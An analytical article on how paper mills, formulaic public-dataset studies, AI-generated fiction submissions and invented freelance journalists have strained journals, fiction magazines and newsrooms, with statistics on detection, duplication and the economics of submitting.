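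A wider search found 48 similar papers on various genes. In 30 of them, the control sequence, which should have had no effect, was one that suppresses TPD52L2. A laboratory can copy a wrong sequence from an earlier paper, so the error alone doesn't prove fraud. But the same sequence can't suppress a gene in one experiment and have no effect on the cells in another, and some of the results required it to do both. According to *Semi-automated fact-checking of nucleotide sequence reagents in biomedical research publications*, 38 of the 48 papers misidentified at least one sequence. Journals had retracted 14 of them by 2019.

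Byrne and Labbé also measured how much the papers' vocabulary differed, on a scale from 0 (the same words, equally often) to 1 (no words in common). Pairs of papers from one medical journal averaged 0.65. Pairs drawn from fifteen of the suspect papers averaged 0.44, and even the least similar pair, at 0.51, was more alike than 99% of pairs from the journal.

Gene topics suit bulk production because there are so many of them. Humans have about 40,000 known genes, counting those that don't code for proteins. Pairing each with 20 types of cancer would give 800,000 possible titles, and for most of them a writer can truthfully say that nobody has studied this gene in this cancer. Byrne and colleagues add that each experiment yields a small set of numbers, which anyone with basic software can invent. Faking a whole-genome study, by contrast, takes about as much effort as doing one.

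Mills reuse images and data as well as text. Elisabeth Bik and three pseudonymous colleagues exposed one such mill in 2020. Bik's *The Tadpole Paper Mill* (Science Integrity Digest, 2020) describes more than 400 papers with Western blots, images in which proteins show up as dark bands. The bands were smooth and evenly spaced, a little like tadpoles, and the same backgrounds recurred from paper to paper. Doctors at one hospital in Jining signed 101 of the papers, with little overlap between the author lists. Nobody knows whether anyone did the experiments. Bik suggests that some mills may run real laboratories and sell the same image to several customers as the result of different experiments. This fits one of the TPD52L2 retractions, in which the authors had outsourced their experiments to a biotechnology company, according to the notice.

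Science Integrity Digest's *the octopaper* (2020) describes a case of recycled patient data. Eight papers from seven Chinese hospitals reported on different patients with different cancers, but their survival curves, which plot the share of patients still alive over time, were identical or very similar. Their tables of risk factors also matched. The papers appeared in five journals and shared no authors, so a reviewer who saw only one had nothing to compare it with.

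It is hard to say how much of the cancer literature comes from such templates. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar and colleagues trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted mill papers and an equal number of presumably genuine ones. The model then flagged 261,245 of 2.6 million cancer papers, or 9.87%. In tests it had caught 87% of mill papers and wrongly flagged between 1% and 4% of the others. If those rates held throughout the literature, between 7% and 10% of cancer papers would have come from mills. But the presumably genuine papers in the tests came mostly from elite journals and from countries with few or no mill retractions. The model may wrongly flag ordinary honest papers more often, so the true share could be lower.

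The flagged share rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s, and the number of flagged papers peaked in 2022. Scancar and colleagues offer three explanations for the flattening since then. Publishers may have become better at stopping mills, PubMed (the main index of medical research) may not have caught up with recent papers, or mills may have moved to new templates once AI tools became available.

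### One predictor, one disease

A newer template needs no invented data. NHANES, a US health survey, covers about 10,000 people in each two-year round with interviews, examinations and tests, and the latest round recorded more than 700 variables. Anyone can download the results, and free software packages fetch and analyse them. A writer picks one predictor, such as blood cadmium level, and one disease, such as depression. A standard program tests whether the two are associated, and a language model can draft the text about the result. Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, describe the aim as making the process as "frictionless" as possible.

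For *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak and colleagues searched two databases for titles that named NHANES and used words such as "association" and "cross-sectional". Two researchers screened the results and kept only studies that linked a single predictor to a health condition, which left 341 papers in 147 journals. Journals published about four of these a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Primary authors with Chinese affiliations wrote 2 of the 25 papers published up to 2020 and 292 of the 316 later papers.

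A search for titles of a certain form misses papers on the same subject with different titles, so part of the growth could reflect a change in how authors word titles. The number of papers that mention the survey at all has grown more slowly, though still fast.

The 341 papers covered 169 predictors and 138 conditions, which allow more than 23,000 possible pairs. Some variables served as both predictor and outcome. One paper treated C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, as a predictor of gum disease, while another treated a raised level of it as the outcome. Suchak and colleagues note that somebody could produce more papers by reversing predictor and outcome.

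### How chance produces findings

Researchers usually call an association statistically significant if data with no real association would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time. If somebody tests 100 variables that have nothing to do with depression, 5 of them will look significant on average. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one reaches significance is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%.

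A researcher who runs 100 tests and writes papers on only the five significant results, without mentioning the other 95 tests, ends up with five findings that each look sound. Reporting all 100 tests would make it obvious that the five results could be due to chance. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* (Mainous, 2025), written from a journal editor's point of view, describes how groups can correlate every variable with every other, keep the significant results and think up a biological explanation afterwards.

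Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more tests. Suchak and colleagues applied this correction to depression, the most popular condition in their sample, which 28 papers had linked to 28 predictors. They pooled the 28 results as if one team had run all the tests, then used the Benjamini–Yekutieli method. It ranks the p-values, the probabilities of getting such a result by chance, from smallest to largest. It then multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and by a further factor (about 3.9 for 28 tests) that allows for the tests being related, and divides the result by the p-value's rank.

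The paper on inflammatory bowel disease had a p-value of 0.002, the thirteenth smallest of the 28, so its corrected value is 0.002 × 28 ÷ 13 × 3.9, or about 0.017. That passes the 5% threshold. The correction raised the muscle mass paper's p-value from 0.008 to 0.059, which fails. Thirteen of the 28 findings survived the correction.

The count of 13 depends on the method. All 28 findings would have passed the simpler and more common Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which leaves out the last factor. They had been selected for being significant, and a set of results whose p-values are all below 5% can't fail that correction. The important number is how many tests people ran without publishing them, which nobody knows. If they had tried all 169 predictors in the sample on depression, the simpler correction would also leave 13.

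A finding can also survive correction and still not be useful. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) describes three simple NHANES papers that linked vitamin D to depression. A more careful analysis of the same survey found that the link disappears after accounting for diet quality and whether people can afford enough food. The three simple papers had 30 citations in total on Google Scholar, while the more careful one had two.

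Suchak and colleagues also found that authors often used only part of the data. Of 14 papers on an index of inflammation, ten left out available survey years. Two of the 14 linked the index to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had suitable data from 1999 to 2020. Choosing the years gives an author more chances of a significant result and makes two papers on the same question look different. The papers gave no reasons for leaving years out, though there can be good ones.

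### Nine datasets above forecast

NHANES is one of many public health datasets. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) checked which of 36 such datasets had attracted more papers than expected from past growth. They excluded five, four because they had too few papers and one because it had only recently opened to researchers.

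Spick and colleagues forecast the number of papers with a method called ARIMA, which predicts each change in the number partly from the previous change and partly from the error in the previous prediction. They fitted it to data from 2014–2022, extended the forecast to 2025 and calculated a range that should contain the true figure 95% of the time. They counted a dataset as suspicious if its 2025 total was above that range.

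Nine of the 31 datasets rose above the band, including NHANES, UK Biobank (a genetic and medical database), the Global Burden of Disease study, and FAERS (a US system for reporting drug side effects). By the arithmetic above, fewer than one should rise that high by chance, so chance doesn't explain the nine that did.

Together the nine produced 7,655 papers in 2022 and 23,005 in 2025, three times as many. The 2025 figure was 11,577 above the forecast of about 11,400, which already allowed for growth of roughly half in three years. Papers matching the word "genomics", which Spick and colleagues used for comparison, increased by a factor of 1.4.

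The number of papers using NHANES and the Global Burden of Disease rose above trend in 2023, and the number using FAERS did so in 2024. For two other American databases, the increase accelerated most in 2025. Spick and colleagues see people discovering new datasets but no obvious sign that they are abandoning old ones, whereas Byrne and Stender had expected authors and mills to exhaust one dataset before moving on to the next.

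*Beyond "Epidemiological Alchemy" in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI* (2026) argues that fully public datasets are the most vulnerable and that an application process encourages better-designed studies. Publication growth across nine datasets supports this only partly. MIMIC, a collection of intensive-care records, requires credentials, and the Chinese ageing survey CHARLS requires an application, but the number of papers using them still rose by factors of 2.3 and 2.9, respectively.

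Titles also became more alike. Spick and colleagues counted how often particular words appeared in the titles of papers on each dataset. The table shows some of the largest changes, along with the largest change for UK Biobank.

| Dataset | Word in title | Share of titles, 2022 | Share of titles, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC WONDER (US public health statistics) | trends | 19.7% | 68.8% |
| FAERS | faers | 26.0% | 54.8% |
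| Global Burden of Disease | analysis | 20.6% | 41.8% |
| CHARLS | charls | 9.1% | 29.3% |
| NHANES | association | 26.2% | 41.4% |
| UK Biobank | risk | 28.5% | 32.5% |

Among "genomics" papers, no word's frequency changed by more than 2.5 percentage points. Papers using CDC WONDER are the clearest case of a template, because most of them also used the same software and sequence of steps. Authors in Pakistan published one such paper in 2022 and 553 in 2025. The evidence of a template is much weaker for UK Biobank papers, whose titles barely changed. UK Biobank had also released new data in the meantime, which would attract honest researchers too.

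The forecast detects a break in a trend, but it can't show why anyone wrote a paper. Anything that changed after 2022 could have contributed, including new data, new software, new promotion rules and chatbots. The baseline also covers only nine years, which is little data for fitting a model. The excess equals half of the 2025 papers, but nobody can identify which papers make up that half. Neither the forecast nor the title counts show whether a given author used AI. Spick and colleagues add that formulaic papers rarely contain tortured phrases, one of the usual signs of a mill.

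Such papers may do more damage in drug safety than elsewhere. FAERS collects voluntary reports, so it can't show how common a side effect is or whether the drug caused it. A template study of those reports can frighten patients about a safe drug or understate the risks of a dangerous one.

### The same study six times

A template with a limited set of popular variables will eventually produce the same study twice. Maupin and colleagues looked for such repeats in NHANES papers published between January 2021 and July 2025. They counted papers as redundant if they tested the same predictor against the same outcome in the same national population, with only small differences, such as in survey years or age limits. They excluded papers on special groups, such as cancer survivors.

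Of 3,465 papers on the listed variables, 411 were redundant, covering 156 pairs of predictor and outcome. Six papers in one year linked chronic kidney disease to the oxidative balance score, which rates diet and habits. The number of redundant papers rose about 17-fold, from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the number of papers using the survey doubled.

Plagiarism software may miss these papers because it looks for matching strings of words, and two papers can report the same study in different sentences. To test this, Maupin and colleagues used chatbots to rewrite published papers on three of the most duplicated pairs, changing the figures to suit a slightly different group of survey participants. They ran the three manuscripts through iThenticate, a program that many publishers use. The similarity scores were 26%, 19% and 14%, all too low to trigger an automatic warning.

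Three manuscripts are too few to measure how often the software fails, and Maupin and colleagues do not suggest that theirs would have got past a careful editor or reviewer. The chatbots also made mistakes that people had to fix, but each manuscript still took only about two hours. That speed makes one claim from China more believable. The OECD's *AI-Driven Mass Production of Fake Academic Papers Exposed in China* (2025), an entry in its log of AI incidents, lists news stories about a ghostwriter who used AI to write 30 papers. One headline says it took a week and another says a day. At two hours each, 30 papers would take 60 hours, which would fit in a long working week but not in a day.

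### Mass production without a mill

Researchers with real data, free software and pressure to publish could produce many of these manuscripts without a mill. A hospital doctor who needs a paper can now choose two variables, run the analysis and have a chatbot write up the results. Maupin and colleagues also describe researchers who use AI to enter an unfamiliar field without knowing that others have already published the same result.

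TriNetX, a collection of patient records that only licensed institutions can use, was another of the nine datasets that appeared in more papers than forecast. The growth came mainly from the United States, where annual papers using it rose from 205 to 1,309. Many of these were aimed at conferences and tied to medical schools. Someone at a medical school with a licence has little reason to pay a mill for a paper they can produce themselves.

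Maupin and colleagues write that they see "no other plausible explanation" for the surge in redundant papers than authors buying from the same hidden source. This claim is too strong, and it is hard to reconcile with their admission that they can't tell mills from well-meaning newcomers. Their lists contained 217 predictors and 162 outcomes, or about 35,000 possible pairs. If 3,465 papers had each picked a pair independently and at random, about 325 of them would have shared a pair with another paper, which isn't far below the 411 they found.

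A newly fashionable health index attracts many researchers at once, which could put six papers on one pair even though random choice almost never would. The rapid growth in duplicates doesn't require a common source either, because the number of duplicates rises roughly with the square of the number of papers. A fourfold increase in simple NHANES studies would multiply duplicates by about 16, and Suchak and colleagues' count of these studies rose nearly sixfold between 2022 and October 2024.

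Some evidence does point to mills. Redundant papers often went to journals at nearly the same time, as one would expect if a seller were offering several versions of a manuscript. The best evidence comes from the publisher Frontiers, whose journals received 56 NHANES submissions in January 2023 and 286 in November 2024. Mainous reports that one of these journals, *Frontiers in Medicine*, rejected 60 such submissions in 2024. Its editorial office turned down 46 over integrity concerns, 19 of them solely because of evidence that a mill had produced them. Frontiers keeps its criteria secret so that mills can't adapt to them, which also prevents outsiders from checking those 19 decisions.

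## Generated stories and the pull of higher pay rates

Fiction magazines were receiving copied stories before chatbots existed. *Clarkesworld*, a monthly science fiction and fantasy magazine that Neil Clarke founded in 2006, began to get more of them early in the Covid pandemic. *A Concerning Trend* (Clarke, 2023) describes how some people put their own names on published stories, while others first ran the stories through paraphrasing software, the kind that leaves tortured phrases in scientific papers. In 2021 Clarke received a mangled copy of "Human Error", a Raymond F. Jones story from a 1956 magazine. He banned the people he caught, and some complained that they needed the money.

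### Clarkesworld in February 2023

Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions* quotes a news report that Clarke used to deal with about ten plagiarised stories in a typical month. Plagiarism rose again towards the end of 2022, and then people discovered ChatGPT. The table shows how many submissions led Clarke to ban the sender.

| Period | Submissions that led to a ban |
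|---|---|
| Each month up to October 2022 | fewer than 20 |
| December 2022 | 50 |
| January 2023 | 100 to 115 |
| 1–15 February 2023 | nearly 350 |
| 1–20 February 2023 | more than 500 |

Clarke published these figures as a graph, and most of the numbers in circulation were read off it, which probably explains why accounts of January differ slightly. The lower numbers here come from a reader's email in Marginal Revolution's *One path for science fiction submissions?* (2023).

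In mid-February Clarke wrote that 38% of the month's submissions had led to bans. If that 38% was 350 stories, *Clarkesworld* had received about 920 in fifteen days, and about 570 of them had not led to bans. The magazine normally received 1,100 a month, or about 590 in fifteen days of February. Honest writers were therefore sending about as many stories as usual, and the generated stories were in addition to theirs.

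More than 50 submissions arrived before noon on 20 February, and Clarke closed the magazine to new work. Good e-Reader reported that the magazine had by then received 700 stories by people and 500 by machines that month, which puts the machine share at 42%.

The generated stories were easy to reject. RealClearBooks' *Drowning in Slop* (2024) gives Clarke's summary of a typical plot. In the year 2250-something, the Earth's environment is collapsing and only three scientists can save it. The story spends a paragraph describing each scientist, then skips to the celebrations without explaining what they did.

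But somebody has to open a bad story to find out that it is bad. Sheila Williams reads every submission to *Asimov's Science Fiction* herself, and she found all the AI ones dreadful. She normally gets 700 stories a month and buys about six. Her editorial *CHAT GPT and Me* (2024) reports 712 submissions in December 2022, 899 in January 2023 and 1,088 in February. The nearly 400 extra stories in February would have taken her 32 hours to read at five minutes each.

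### From floods to published stories

*Clarkesworld* reopened to submissions in March 2023 with a filter that Clarke wrote himself and has not described publicly, but the generated stories kept coming. In May 2025 he wrote that he had banned thousands of people, and that submissions now arrived in bursts, some of them much worse than the one that had closed the magazine to submissions.

*2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (Clarke, 2026) reports that the magazine received 14,805 submissions in 2025, or 1,233 a month, about 130 a month more than in 2024. This total leaves out the stories that led to bans, but includes stories Clarke thought AI had helped to write or translate when he wasn't sure enough to ban anyone. These suspected stories also rose by about 130 a month, so they account for all of the growth in the total. Clarke hasn't said how many stories led to bans that year, so nobody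 can work out what share of everything sent to the magazine was machine-generated.

According to Clarke, the first waves of stories were entirely machine-written and came from outside the United States. By 2025, more of the suspicious stories were partly generated, and he now calls the US the main source. But Americans send 60.5% of all his submissions, so they could be the largest group of cheaters without being more likely to cheat than other people.

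Other editors have had the same trouble. *Uncanny Magazine*, which opens to submissions only for short periods, received 2,800 stories in two weeks in the late summer of 2025, nearly 200 a day. Its editor, Michael Damian Thomas, wrote in the magazine's *The Uncanny Valley* that AI was a big reason for the number. He uses no detection software and had not blocked anyone, so this is an experienced reader's impression rather than a count. *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* closed for a time in 2023. The founder of Bards and Sages, a small publisher, told 404 Media that generated submissions were the "final straw" after 22 years.

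By 2026 at the latest, an experienced editor could mistake a chatbot's story for a person's, though Williams had assured reporters in February 2023 that none would. In July, Translunar Travelers Lounge (2026) took down a story from its February issue after learning that others in the field had accused the writer of using AI and several pen names to sell to multiple magazines. The magazine's investigation found that the writer had also submitted several times in one reading period under different names. Solarpunk Magazine concluded that the same person was behind two stories in its March issue, published under different bylines.

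*Apex Magazine* removed a story that it suspected of being written with AI assistance. Its editor, Lesley Conner, wrote in *Reality, Exhaustion, and AI* in October that several publishers and magazines had recently found such a story in print or close to it. She expects more to get through. On 3 December, The Martello Journal apologised for publishing such a story. In *We Got Hosed* (2026), the journal says that it acted on an anonymous tip and its own analysis, and that the contributor denies using AI. Most of these cases rest on similar inference, and confessions are rare.

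Fiction editors therefore now face two problems. Many people still send work that an editor can dismiss after a page, and a much smaller number send work good enough to buy.

### Where the submissions went first

Clarke asked other editors in early 2023 whether they had the same problem. They did, but prominent magazines that were always open to submissions had it much worse than those that opened only at certain times or paid less. He attributed this to the websites and video channels promoting ways to "write for money", which focused mostly on venues that were always open and had high rates per word.

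This is payment-rate targeting, the practice of sending submissions to the venues that pay most per piece or per word. The senders didn't need to know anything about science fiction, because somebody else had already listed the venues. In their covering letters, they claimed to be long-time readers of *Asimov's*, but Williams thought it clear that they had never heard of the magazine before finding it in some guide to making money.

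The figures from the two magazines fit this account. Willison (2023) noted that *Clarkesworld* paid 12 cents a word at the time, and by 20 February it had received 500 generated stories, 71% as many as the human ones. *Asimov's* paid 8 to 10 cents, and its submissions for the whole month rose by 55%. But two magazines are too few to separate the effect of pay from that of fame. *Clarkesworld* is also free to read online, which makes it easier for someone compiling a list to find.

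Magazines that received few generated stories tend to differ from *Clarkesworld* in several ways at once. *AI Is Fueling a Science Fiction Scam That Hurts Publishers* (Burke, 2024) reports that literary magazines with a reading fee (often around $3), short submission periods or postal submissions had mostly avoided the problem. *Image*, a Seattle magazine of art and faith, had seen no submissions that its editors suspected were generated, and its publisher told Post Alley (2024) that this was probably because many of its contributors had been sending work for years. A proper test of the effect of pay would compare generated submissions across many magazines with similar opening hours and different rates, but few editors publish the counts this would need.

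The evidence that limited submission periods protect magazines has also weakened. Clarke predicted in 2023 that they would bring only a short reprieve, and *Uncanny*'s two-week submission period in 2025 suggests that he was right. Anyone who knows the dates can generate a story in time.

Brokers such as ARDA choose venues too, but they go by indexing, and none of their clients is looking for a journal that pays.

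### When sending a story pays

A person who wants only the money should send a story when the chance of acceptance multiplied by the fee exceeds the cost of making and sending it. If *p* is the chance, *F* the fee and *c* the cost, sending pays when

*p* × *F* > *c*

and the break-even chance is *c* ÷ *F*.

*Clarkesworld* now pays 14 cents a word, according to its October 2026 listing in Duotrope, a magazine directory for writers. A 5,000-word story therefore earns $700. The table uses an assumed value of $15 an hour for the sender's time and ignores the price of the software.

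| Time to make and send the story | Cost | Break-even chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | $600 | 86% |
| 5 hours | $75 | 11%, or 1 in 9 |
| 1 hour | $15 | 2.1%, or 1 in 47 |
| 10 minutes | $2.50 | 0.36%, or 1 in 280 |
| 1 minute | $0.25 | 0.04%, or 1 in 2,800 |

As the cost approaches zero, so does the break-even chance, and in the end any hope of acceptance is enough.

Every writer has a low chance of acceptance. *Clarkesworld* prints six to eight stories a month, or about 84 a year, which is roughly 0.6% of 14,805 submissions. *Asimov's* buys six in 700, about 0.9%. Steffen reports in *Diabolical Plots Lineup Announcement!* that his magazine accepted 25 of the 1,797 stories it received in July 2025, or 1.4%.

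At *Clarkesworld*'s rate, a submission earns its writer about $4 on average, and no one spends 40 hours on a story for that amount. Sending a rejected story to another magazine raises the average a little, but Burke, who has sold fiction to both *Clarkesworld* and *Asimov's*, says writing stories has never earned her anything close to the minimum wage. She thinks people write short stories mainly for love and glory.

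Somebody who needs ten minutes to make a story and believes that a chatbot's story is as good as the average submission expects $4 for $2.50 of effort, so submitting seems worthwhile. But this person overestimates *p*. Clarke says that *Clarkesworld* has never published a generated story, and that none of the suspicious stories of 2025 had a chance of reaching the second round of reading. If *p* is zero, the expected payment is also zero, however quickly the story is made.

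But Clarke can't know that *p* was exactly zero. He counts only the generated stories he caught, all of which he rejected, so any he unknowingly accepted would appear in his figures as ordinary acceptances. The stories that other magazines removed in 2026 show that the chance is above zero for at least some machine-written work.

The break-even chance also depends on the value of the submitter's time and the length of the story. For someone whose time is worth $2 an hour, ten minutes cost 33 cents and the break-even chance falls to 1 in 2,100. The magazine pays by the word and takes stories of up to 22,000 words, so a novella of that length would earn $3,080. A chatbot user would spend little more time producing it than a shorter story.

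Sending many generated stories helps less than it would if each had an independent chance of selling, because chatbots gave many users much the same story, and an editor who has rejected the one about the three scientists will reject it every time. With independent 1-in-280 chances, somebody who sent 280 stories would have a 63% chance of selling at least one. *Clarkesworld* also asks writers to wait a week after each reply before submitting again. That allows about 50 stories a year under one name, which would earn about $200 on average at the ordinary odds.

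This calculation doesn't fit the partly generated stories that editors now worry about. Somebody who spends an hour improving a chatbot's draft needs a 2.1% chance of acceptance to break even, more than three times the ordinary rate at *Clarkesworld*. A writer who places several such stories may have beaten those odds, but outsiders don't know how many rejections came first. Some writers may also want something other than money. According to the journal, the contributor in the *Martello* case had recently won many awards and publication credits, and a person who wants those has reason to send work to magazines that pay very little.

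### Why it continued when almost nothing sold

The submitters may have been misinformed about their chances. Believing they had a 1 in 280 chance of acceptance would have been enough to justify ten minutes' work, and many probably didn't know that *Clarkesworld* rejects more than 99% of what professional and amateur writers send it. People who had never read the magazine also couldn't tell how far a chatbot's story fell short.

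But someone who is misinformed should give up after a few rejections or a ban. The flood of submissions could last only if new people kept arriving or the old ones came back under new names. Quartz reported that Clarke banned more than 500 people in February 2023, which suggests many beginners trying once or twice, but his ban counts can't distinguish them from a smaller group with many email addresses.

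The other explanation accounts for a steady supply of beginners. Clarke told Burke that the magazines and the people who followed the advice were both victims of the scheme. In his view, the real scammers were the self-appointed experts who promoted short fiction as a way to make money because they wanted views on their videos and sometimes buyers for a course. Jason Sanford, a journalist who covers the genre, also told Burke about videos and tutorials that recommended writing stories with ChatGPT and sending them to magazines. Good e-Reader describes one such website, full of articles written to attract search engines and promising quick money.

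A promoter's income doesn't depend on *p*, because the advertising money and course fees come in before an editor has opened the story. A video can keep recruiting beginners for as long as it stays online, even if many earlier recruits have given up.

Clarke goes further and says the promoters know the method doesn't work. He may be right, but he is inferring this, and neither he nor Sanford gives figures for what any promoter earned. A promoter who sincerely believed the advice could make just as much money from it.

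The two explanations fit together, since the promoters supplied the false estimate of *p* that the submitters acted on. But submitters who were wrong about the odds could still know that their declarations were false. *Clarkesworld*'s guidelines prohibited AI-written work, and its form required writers to declare that they had not used it, but "They just lie," as Clarke put it in a comment quoted by The Daily Wire.

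This account fits the crude stories of 2023 best. The evidence for it comes from covering letters, the timing and what the editors found when they looked for the source. Nobody seems to have surveyed submitters about where they got the idea, how many stories they sent or what they paid for advice. There is even less evidence for the more polished work of 2025 and 2026.

### The comparison with mills

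Paper mills also take their money from the person whose name goes on the work, whether or not the paper has any scientific value. But they sell acceptance, and a mill with no published papers to show would presumably run out of clients, so it has a reason to produce work that looks publishable.

By contrast, someone who sells a video on making money with ChatGPT leaves all the work to the viewer and loses nothing when an editor rejects the story. That is probably why the stories were so bad, and why a rejection rate of almost 100% did so little to stop the submissions.

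A bought paper can bring a promotion that pays year after year, while a generated story earns its sender one payment from the magazine. International Publisher asked about $3,250 for all the author slots on an average paper. To earn that much from *Clarkesworld*, someone would have to sell it five 5,000-word stories, which would mean submitting more than 800 at the usual acceptance rate.

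## Invented journalists and generated pitches

In January 2026, three editors at The Tyee, a Canadian news site, received near-identical pitches within three minutes of each other. *Who's Sending AI Scam Story Pitches to Newsrooms?* (Krichel, 2026) reports that each was about 140 words long and probably machine-written. Such a pitch describes reporting that nobody has done yet, so an editor has little to check. If the editor accepts it, the sender gets a deadline, a fee and professional help with the draft.

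### "Margaux Blanchard"

In April 2025 Business Insider published two first-person essays by a freelancer using the name Margaux Blanchard, one about working from home as a parent and the other about having a first child at 45. In May *Wired* ran Blanchard's article about couples who hold weddings inside games such as Minecraft. At least six publications in Britain and the United States carried the byline. Tobitt (2025) investigated the articles for the British trade publication Press Gazette in *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles*, and found that most of them named people she could not trace, including a 34-year-old officiant in Chicago who supposedly specialised in online ceremonies.

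Tobitt's *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* quotes the magazine's account of how the article got through. The idea suited *Wired* perfectly, and Blanchard answered the editors' notes promptly and politely. After publication, though, Blanchard could not supply the details that the payment system required and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. A suspicious editor ran the article through two AI-text detectors, and both rated it as probably human. The editors did not conclude that AI had made up the story until they had rechecked its details and written to Blanchard again. They admitted that the article had not received the fact-check and senior edit that first-time contributors should generally get.

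*Wired* removed the article two weeks after publishing it. The editors told readers only that it did not meet their standards, and Blanchard kept pitching. In August Jacob Furedi, who edits a reportage publication called Dispatch, received a proposal for a visit to Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado where death investigators supposedly trained on real human remains. Furedi could find nothing about the town, which does not exist. Blanchard replied that Gravemont "doesn't advertise itself", mentioned public records requests but ignored Furedi when he asked to see them, and asked for £500 for a trip of five to seven days. Furedi alerted Press Gazette, and Business Insider took both essays down within two and a half hours of hearing from Tobitt.

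Blanchard's confirmed earnings are small. Naked Politics, a British site for young readers, paid £75, and the magazine *Index on Censorship* paid an undisclosed fee. Nobody has confirmed what *Wired* or Business Insider paid, if anything.

On 30 August, somebody using the name Andrew Frelon claimed to be behind Blanchard. Tobitt (2025), in *AI hoaxer, a fake X account and the case of Margaux Blanchard*, identifies Frelon as Tim Boucher, a web safety specialist in Quebec who had earlier fooled *Rolling Stone* by posing as a spokesman for an AI-generated band. In a post tagged "satire" and "fiction", he wrote that he had built a system that spotted or invented trends and sent out pitches "mostly without intervention". The claim is unverified, so the Blanchard case doesn't prove that software was selling articles by itself in 2025.

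Business Insider later removed many other first-person essays. The Local, an online magazine in Toronto, cites a count by The Daily Beast of at least 34 essays under 13 bylines. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such cases, gives a later total of 38. The editor-in-chief, Jamie Heller, told staff that the site had concerns about the authors' "identity or veracity" and had found no problem with its news articles. Essays about the writer's own life are easy to fake because they usually quote nobody an editor could call. Heller's explanation doesn't establish whether AI wrote all 38 essays or whether one person used several of the names.

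### "Victoria Goldiee"

In late September 2025 Nicholas Hune-Brown, executive editor of The Local, posted an open call for stories about the privatisation of health care. His previous open call, more than a year earlier, had brought in the usual mixture of good and unsuitable ideas. This one brought a flood of pitches from around the world, and he liked one from Victoria Goldiee about medical care sold by subscription. She said she had written for three well-known Canadian publications and had already interviewed several people for the story, including the Toronto doctor Danielle Martin. The magazine assigned it to her.

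Hune-Brown wondered why a freelancer would do so many interviews with no guarantee of payment. Martin told him she had never heard of Goldiee. When he asked for examples of her Canadian work, Goldiee sent a link to a newsletter someone else had written. He started writing to the people Goldiee had quoted in published articles.

Outrider, a non-profit publisher, had run her story about climate change memes. It quoted a Pennsylvania State University communications professor, misidentified as a professor of psychology, who had not spoken to any reporter about the research. An article in the design magazine *Dwell* quoted ten leading designers and architects. One of them and representatives of two others told Hune-Brown that there had been no interview. The *Journal of the Law Society of Scotland* had attributed a remark to Elaine Sutherland, an emerita professor, who denied making it but conceded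 that it was "the sort of thing I might say".

That concession helps explain why the editors noticed nothing. Joshua King, who edits the Scottish journal, said the quotations were what he would have expected those people to say. A chatbot can often produce a believable opinion for anybody whose views are public, so a false quotation may not look odd. Even Sally Augustin, whom the *Dwell* article also quoted, wasn't completely sure that she had never spoken to Goldiee, though she could find no trace of Goldiee in her inbox.

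Hune-Brown also reached Goldiee by phone. She said her personal assistant had interviewed Martin, and she hung up after about five minutes, when Hune-Brown mentioned the Scottish professor. Outrider, *Dwell*, the Scottish journal and *The Guardian* all removed articles under her byline. The *Guardian* piece was a first-person essay about discovering underground music in England, although Goldiee's other articles and profiles placed her in Toronto, the United States, Ghana or Nigeria. Some of her work was genuine; a publicist confirmed that she had interviewed the actor Nico Santos for *Vogue Philippines*.

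Outrider advertises a fee of $1,000 per article, and *Dwell* pays from 50 cents a word. A 1,000-word article at *Dwell*'s minimum rate would earn $500. A reporter who interviewed ten designers for it would earn $50 per interview, with nothing extra for the writing, while someone who invented the interviews would earn the same $500 for very little work.

Other editors already had doubts about Goldiee. The lifestyle site PS had taken down two of her articles because, a former editor recalled, they borrowed far too heavily from other publications. The links then led only to a note about editorial standards, much like the one at *Wired*. The former editor told Hune-Brown that he was the third editor in a couple of months to ask her about Goldiee. Quiet removals like this save embarrassment but leave the next editor to discover the problem alone. When The Local named Goldiee, other editors came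 forward. One had assigned her a story that same week, and another was halfway through editing her account of living in a van.

### "Joseph Wales"

In 2025 Steve Dinneen, who edits the magazine of the London newspaper City AM, posted an open call for "big, bold, fun, weird" ideas and received about 300 replies. He was tired and had read many of them when he reached a pitch from Joseph Wales about espionage among London's fried chicken shops. Wales claimed to have spent six weeks undercover.

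*Mass hallucinations*, Dinneen's account of the case in City AM, reports that Wales said he was sitting in a Chicken Cottage in Stratford, where the chain has no branch. He admitted using AI for the pitch, promised he would never use it for the article, and went silent when Dinneen suggested a call.

Dinneen matched the wording of Wales's CV to one on a Kenyan jobs website. The man behind it eventually agreed to a video interview after Dinneen sent him £20 of his own money. He was a copywriter in Nairobi who had taken an English-sounding name years earlier because he thought English-language clients would prefer it. He had added another man's photograph and an American phone number. Some clients paid him in cryptocurrency, and others paid into an online account he had opened with false identity papers.

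Much of that earlier work was honest enough, if dull, such as articles about pest control and personal finance for marketing agencies. One agency's founder confirmed to Dinneen that Wales had written for it for years, and boasted about replacing more than 600 part-time writers with an AI tool. Wales said his income collapsed in 2023. He then paid for a service that alerted him to open calls, and used the chatbot DeepSeek to generate a pitch tailored to Dinneen's magazine. "I'm not a scammer, I'm just doing what I have to to survive," he said.

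City AM never commissioned the chicken story, so it didn't pay him. A website about vinyl records did publish his essay about listening to a damaged Led Zeppelin album with his father. He told Dinneen that the essay was "pure fiction", and the site's owner has since removed it. Nobody has reported whether she paid for it. Dinneen thought most of what the man told him was probably true but couldn't be sure.

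Open calls suit this method because they show what the editor wants. Hune-Brown suspected that a chatbot had reworked his own request into the pitch he liked. Blanchard went further with an editor at another magazine, who had rejected a vague proposal and invented an example to show what was missing. Blanchard replied with a new reporting plan and promised to interview the person in the example.

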